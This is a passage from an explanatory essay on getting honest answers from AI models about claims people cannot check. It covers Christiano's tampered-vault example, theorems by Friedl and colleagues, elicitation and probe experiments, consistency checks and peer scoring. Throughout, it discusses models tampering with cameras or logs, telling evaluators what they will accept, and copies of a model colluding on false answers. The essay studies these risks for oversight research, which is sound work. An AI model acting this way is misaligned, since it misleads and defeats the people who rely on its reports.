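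If each camera shows the whole vault, more than half of the cameras must give a true picture for people to know whether the diamond is there. With five cameras, people can tolerate two false pictures. With four, two false pictures might show a diamond while the two true ones show an empty stand, and people couldn't tell from the footage which pair to believe.

Adding cameras helps only if their number grows faster than the number the model can tamper with. Christiano and colleagues call it "unnecessarily dangerous and unstable" to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the AI that runs its vault. It is better to have some measurements that people know the model can't tamper with. In the phone-network study, if these trusted measurements are sufficient by themselves, the monitor still works even when all the others are false.

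People can keep some measurements out of a model's reach. They can store copies of a log with organizations that use different systems, and choose which checks to run only after the model has made its claim. They can also write down what would count as failure before anyone can persuade them otherwise, and avoid giving all the auditing to copies of the same model.

Physical barriers can fail too. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials opened supposedly tamper-proof bottles and replaced athletes' urine with clean samples, which they passed through a hole in the laboratory wall. Better drug tests would still have found no drugs, because the replacement urine was clean. The scheme came to light after the laboratory's former director described it to journalists, and investigators found scratches on the bottles. A model that could alter an archive by itself might not need a human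 accomplice who could later confess.

Even if people keep checking, a model's growing influence can limit what they find. Suppose the first check has a 10% chance of catching a fault, and each later check has a tenth less chance than the one before (9%, then 8.1%, and so on). Even if the results are independent, 44 checks will catch the fault about 64% of the time, compared with 99% if the chance stayed at 10%, and continuing forever would barely improve on that 64%. Better instruments could instead raise the chance of catching a fault, as they did for the stored Olympic samples. Whether waiting helps people find the truth depends on whether their ability to check grows faster than the model's ability to interfere.

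## From checked claims to claims that are never checked

However well people protect their checks, they will have to act on some of a model's answers before anyone can check them, and on others that nobody will ever check. Premise 5 of the hopeful argument is that a model trained on settled claims also answers honestly in these cases. The less people can observe, the more they rely on this premise.

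### From a day to a year

Christiano hoped in 2020 that a model that learns to predict the next day might also be right about the next year, but he said he didn't know whether this kind of transfer would make long-term predictions accessible. The model could fail through ordinary error, because small daily errors add up. A simulation with a 1% chance of going wrong on each simulated day is right about the next day 99% of the time, but it has less than a 3% chance of getting through a year without a mistake. The model could also form a correct forecast for the year and output a different one.

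A commenter asked Christiano why he counted the simplest model's answers as accessible, since that model might mislead people on every question they can't check. Christiano replied that a model makes the weight of Neptune accessible only if it transfers to reporting the weight correctly, and not if it reports 100 kilograms. The commenter answered that this doesn't help much in practice, because someone who can't weigh Neptune can't tell whether the model has transferred correctly, and so has no reason to trust its answer even when it is right.

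The commenter's point seems correct, so people need some reason to expect honesty to transfer before they see the answers. Christiano thought the reasons might point either way. An evaluation simulator may be shorter to describe than an honest reporter, which has to translate the model's internal picture into words. But the simulator does extra work each time, because it has to work out what is true and then what people will accept. Which reporter developers get may therefore depend on whether training favours models that are short to describe or ones that need little computation.

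### Two theorems about feedback

To make the problem precise, Friedl and colleagues call a model robustly capable if it does as well as possible both in its training conditions and under every change in how its environment behaves. Suppose their weather reporter learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed at zero, and developers score its answers against readings from another station. A robustly capable model would stop answering "no wind" and estimate the wind from the temperature and rainfall.

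Where people know the truth, rewarding honesty is easy. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who earns a reward for each call that an infallible video review confirms. If she trusts her linesmen, she should follow them, and if she wrongly suspects them of taking bribes, she should overrule them. In both cases her best policy is to call what she believes. It is harder to determine what a model learns to do when nobody can check its claims. Scoring rules don't solve this problem because they reward a forecaster for honesty about claims that somebody will score, while people using a deployed model want honesty about claims that earn it no reward.

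The first theorem concerns bad feedback. An evaluator makes a learnable mistake if the model's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. In the code-checking example, an engineer who always overlooks one kind of memory error makes learnable mistakes, but one who occasionally clicks the wrong button doesn't, because nobody can predict which labels will be wrong. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator, because an honest model would lose reward wherever the evaluator was predictably wrong.

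The other theorem covers perfect feedback. Suppose the engineer labels all the training code correctly but would miss a subtle flaw in some other code. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Consider two goals, giving the answer that is most probably true and giving the answer that the engineer would give.
2. Both goals require the same answers throughout training, so a model that is optimal for one is optimal for the other.
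3. Some possible model pursues the engineer's answer perfectly everywhere.
4. If training may produce any robustly capable model, it may produce this one.
5. When this model meets the subtle flaw, it approves the code.

The theorem about learnable mistakes also assumes that the model's answers affect nothing except its own reward, so forecasts that change events would be an additional problem.

### Predicting what the record will say

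Both theorems apply to delayed feedback if we replace the engineer with the record people have when they score a claim. Suppose developers wait ten years, and a model has learned to predict what the record will contain by then.

| What happens to the stone a thief left in the vault | Final record | Honest reporter | Model that predicts the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jeweller recognises it as glass | Fake | Fake | Fake |
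| It fools every jeweller | Genuine | Fake | Genuine |
| Nobody ever tests it | None | Fake | Unclear |

Waiting leaves fewer questions on which the two models disagree, but it does nothing about the ones that remain.

A model that has learned to predict records may still give useful answers about claims that nobody investigates, even though there is no record to predict. Suppose a fake stone is believed to be genuine and no jeweller ever tests it. The model might predict what a jeweller's test would have found and say "fake", which is as useful as an honest reporter's answer. Or it might predict what people will go on believing and say "genuine". Both habits fit every claim that people have settled, so training on settled claims doesn't determine which one the model acquires.

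The theorem about learnable mistakes shows why it is risky to fill gaps in the record, for instance by writing "no tampering" whenever inspectors find none. A model that can distinguish skilled tampering from clumsy tampering can predict which cases inspectors will miss, and it scores best by denying that tampering occurred in those cases. Random clerical errors do much less damage. If 1% of the entries are wrong in no predictable way, the true answer is still the one most likely to match the record, and a model that is certain of an answer only has to lower its reported probability from 100% to 99%. Developers are therefore better off leaving a doubtful claim unscored than guessing its outcome, although discarding claims can bias training in other ways, as it did with undiscovered tampering.

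Developers can catch some models that predict the result of a check rather than the truth. They could train a model on doping tests whose first result was right, then ask it about the Olympic samples that failed only on retesting. A model that predicts first results would say those athletes were clean, but a model that predicts final results would answer correctly. Better checks let people rule out models that simulate weaker checks, but they can't rule out a model that simulates the best check people have.

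### How much the theorems prove

The theorem about perfect feedback shows that failure is possible, but not how likely it is. The result depends largely on one definition. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. It follows almost immediately that such a strategy could produce the worse one. Their abstract describes the result more broadly, as ruling out certainty for any training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour, but the theorem covers only training that is indifferent between equally capable models.

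Real training favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If it reliably favoured honest reporters, the theorem wouldn't apply, but nobody has shown that it reliably favours them, or that it favours simulators. Real models also aren't optimal under every possible change, so some may understand too little about their training to simulate the people checking them. Christiano considered relying on this but was sceptical, because models would lose this limitation as they learned more about their own situation.

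So even if a model has a perfect record on checked claims, people can't infer that it is honest in unchecked ones unless they also know something about what training tends to produce. Experiments can provide some evidence about that.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Early results were encouraging. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues reported that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute this. They estimated the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks from the answers of more than 4,000 language models, using a formula from educational testing:

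probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + *e*^−(θ − β)).

Here θ is a model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. When its ability is one point above the difficulty, the chance is 73%.

In one study, researchers sorted each benchmark's questions into ten groups from easiest to hardest, trained seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training mostly helped with groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. When the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, trained models sometimes did worse than untrained ones.

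The groups were small, which may have limited what the models could learn. The science benchmark ARC had 1,170 questions, so each group had only about 117. The training method may matter too. Kordi's team used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* describes a 2026 experiment with 802 small graph-based problems, in which every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on larger problems, and reinforcement learning worked best.

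Kordi and colleagues also found that how hard a question is for models is only weakly related to how hard it is for people. The highest correlation with any human measure was 0.56, and many were near zero or negative. This matters for premise 5 because people fail to check a claim when it is hard for them. Such a claim may be easy for the model and similar to ones it trained on, so limited transfer from easy to hard questions needn't mean limited transfer from checked to unchecked claims. But these experiments measure whether a model can find the right answer, so they don't test for an evaluation simulator, which can find the right answer but gives a different one.

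Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, came closer to testing this. They tried to get correct judgments from two Llama models without using correct labels for the task. With some methods, they looked for judgments that were consistent with one another. With another, they trained a probe, which reads the model's internal activations, on trivial statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to harder material. They also added complications that real uses would probably have.

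| Complication | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Something is more prominent than truth | Judge maths solutions when a character in the prompt agrees with one of them | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy |
| Something is more prominent than truth | Judge whether politicians' statements are factually correct | Nearly all methods tracked political leaning more closely than correctness |
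| Training examples are nearly all harmless | Pick out malicious computer commands | Only the number-comparison probe scored above 0.75 |
| Some questions have no factual answer | Judge maths solutions mixed with political value judgments | Methods were about as confident on the value judgments |

In the test with malicious commands, the score is the chance that a method rates a random safe example above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. The number-comparison probe scored 0.87 with the larger model, which is strong transfer from such simple training, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

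The test with the agreeing character is the most worrying for premise 5. A method meant to find what is true partly found what somebody in the prompt believed. An evaluation simulator goes wrong in the same way. Less prominent distractions did less harm. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by under 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by under 2. Combining several methods helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures only because they had an answer key. Without one, people might not notice a method's failure until it caused a disaster.

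More varied training may help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes trained on different kinds of true and false statements. Probes trained on any of five ordinary kinds worked well on the other four. A probe trained on sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear, didn't work on those five. Another, trained on a kind of lying called "expectation inverted", scored 0.28 on them, so it usually rated false statements above true ones. But a probe trained on every kind did well on all of them. This supports the version of the hopeful argument in which people observe enough examples of every kind of question, provided they have thought of every kind.

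### Short horizons and long ones

There is less evidence about transfer from short horizons to long ones. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) compares models trained on forecasting with GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model. The larger of the trained models scored higher than GLM-5.3 at short horizons (56.4 against 48.9) but lower at long horizons (52.3 against 57.4).

Forecasts for power grids show a similar pattern. In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026), the best general-purpose forecasting models had nearly half the error of older neural networks when they predicted solar and wind power an hour ahead. Their lead narrowed at 24 hours, and every model's errors grew as it forecast further ahead.

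These comparisons show that skill at one forecasting horizon doesn't reliably predict skill at another, but they don't isolate transfer. A direct test would train a model only on questions that resolve within a month, then score it on questions that take a year. Even this would test forecasting ability more than honesty. Developers can score the one-year forecasts only against a record, and wherever the record is right, a model that predicts the record scores as well as an honest one.

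### Checking answers against each other

People can find some errors without observing any outcome. Suppose a model puts the chance that a sea wall will fail by 2060 at 60% and, when asked separately, puts the chance that it will hold at 60% too. Its two Brier losses will add up to 0.52 whether the wall fails or holds. Answering 50% to both questions would total 0.50 either way, so people can tell today that the model's answers could be better. Predd and colleagues proved that for any set of probabilities that contradict each other, there is a consistent set that scores better whatever happens.

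People can also compare answers over time. If a model puts a probability at 10% now but predicts that its estimate next year will be 30% on average, its answers are inconsistent, because the current estimate should already account for whatever the model predicts it will learn. Some claims about the distant future also have consequences that people can check soon. If the wall is likely to fail by 2060, cracks may appear within a year or two.

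But a consistent set of answers can still be false. If the model assigns a 1% chance to the wall failing and a 99% chance to it holding, it passes the test however dangerous the wall is. An evaluation simulator could produce a consistent description of a world in which the diamond never left the vault, no guard saw anything and no alarm went off. Christiano expected a capable simulator to pass whatever consistency checks people used. He suggested asking two models that can't communicate to give matching accounts, since the truth might be the easiest thing for them to agree on, but he thought this particular scheme was unlikely to work. The models could also easily agree on what a person would conclude from the footage.

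Consistency checks therefore replace observation with the assumption that the truth is easier for a model to keep consistent than any alternative people would accept. One method that gives this assumption some support searches for labels that are logically consistent and easy for the model to predict from each other. Canavan and colleagues report that training on those labels has matched training on correct ones when the training sets were small. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test designed to defeat this method, in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. Nobody could have deduced such an arbitrary preference, but the test shows that the method can find only ideas that are already prominent in the model, and truth may not be the most prominent one.

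### Forecasters who score each other

Without an outcome to check, organisers can also score forecasts against other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, they reward each forecaster for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. In a self-resolving prediction market, forecasters report in turn until the market stops at random, and the organisers score the earlier forecasts against the final one. The last forecaster has seen everyone else's reports, so her forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth if she is honest and well informed.

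Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, illustrate a related idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn before it gets back to where it started? The answer is four, because travelling around the larger circle adds a turn, but most people say three. The people who set the puzzle for the SAT, an American college admissions test, in 1982 also got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that other people will say three, but someone who says three is unlikely to expect anyone to say four. People who can't solve the puzzle themselves can therefore identify the better-informed reasoner by asking each one to predict the other's answer.

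This works if both reasoners are honest, start from the same beliefs and reason perfectly. But if each one earns a reward for predicting the other and for being hard to predict, both can gain by answering at random. Qiu and colleagues propose adding a third reasoner, Carol, who sees Alice's answer and tries to predict Bob's. Carol earns a reward for accuracy, and Alice earns more the more her answer helps Carol.

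But if Alice knows something unrelated to what anyone else will say, reporting it earns her nothing. Suppose only one of several models can tell that the stone in the vault is a perfect fake. The others will say that the diamond is there, so that model gains nothing by disagreeing. Peer scoring therefore gives the weakest incentive to report what only one model knows, which is the knowledge people most need.

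Collusion is another problem. In a self-resolving market with the log score, if everybody honestly forecasts 70%, each forecaster expects a penalty of about 0.61. If all of them, including the last, agree to call the event impossible, their penalty is zero. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group, which makes collusion harder and makes it less likely that only one member knows something. They call this remedy a heuristic and aren't satisfied with it. Peer scoring thus assumes that the forecasters' knowledge overlaps and that they don't coordinate on a false answer. Copies of the same model would probably share much of their knowledge, but they might also coordinate easily.

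### Understanding a model instead of testing it

The impossibility theorems concern training that depends only on what a model does, so developers might avoid them by looking at how the model works. Probes are a simple way to start, but a probe fitted to settled claims may pick up either the model's representation of what is true or its representation of what people will conclude, since both match every label. Developers who use the probe on unchecked claims are therefore relying on an assumption, not observation, that its output means the same thing there as it did on checked claims.

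Alex Flint wanted a much deeper understanding. His *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) imagines a society that invented machine learning before Newton's mechanics. Its scientists train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and the model predicts future positions very accurately. It has presumably learned something like the law of gravity, but nobody can read the law from its millions of weights. The scientists could train the model to explain itself, but because they don't know the law, they could reward an explanation only for being short and sounding plausible. They would get plausible explanations that might not be true.

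Flint concluded that people can't establish a model's honesty by testing its outputs, and need to see that it works internally by searching for the truth and reporting it. He compared machine learning to a chopstick factory where one department makes sticks of every shape and another only scores them. By contrast, engineers in real factories design aeroplanes and telephones from parts they understand, so they have reasons to expect the product to work before they test it.

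Christiano agreed that the success of design in other fields was grounds for hope, but pointed out that in AI it was doing far worse than search, by which he meant training a system and keeping whatever scores well. He thought AI systems might eventually close the gap by doing the design work themselves. In the meantime, he preferred to prepare for developers continuing to rely on search. That was sensible, since developers still build leading language models by training them.

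Other readers doubted that design would be enough. One pointed out that an AI people fully understood at the start would become harder to understand as soon as it learned from a book. Flint accepted that such a system would still search for its own explanations of the world, but argued that people should at least design the part that does the searching. A researcher working on an AI design with a hand-written, understandable learning algorithm replied that inaccessible information was still a very hard problem for that design.

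Another reader questioned whether the planetary model would contain the law of gravity, since ancient astronomers predicted the planets' movements without it. A model built on the wrong theory could match a few hundred days of observations and still be wrong about distant years or a spacecraft's path. People who inspected the model would not find the law, but learning this would give them a good reason not to rely on its long-term predictions.

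Flint's approach replaces observation of the outcome with the assumption that people's account of the model is correct and includes everything that could change the model's answer. People can test parts of such an account by altering something inside the model and checking whether its answers change as expected. An engineer trusts a wing under untried loads because her theory has correctly predicted the behavior of many other wings in tests, but no theory of honesty in language models has a comparable record yet.
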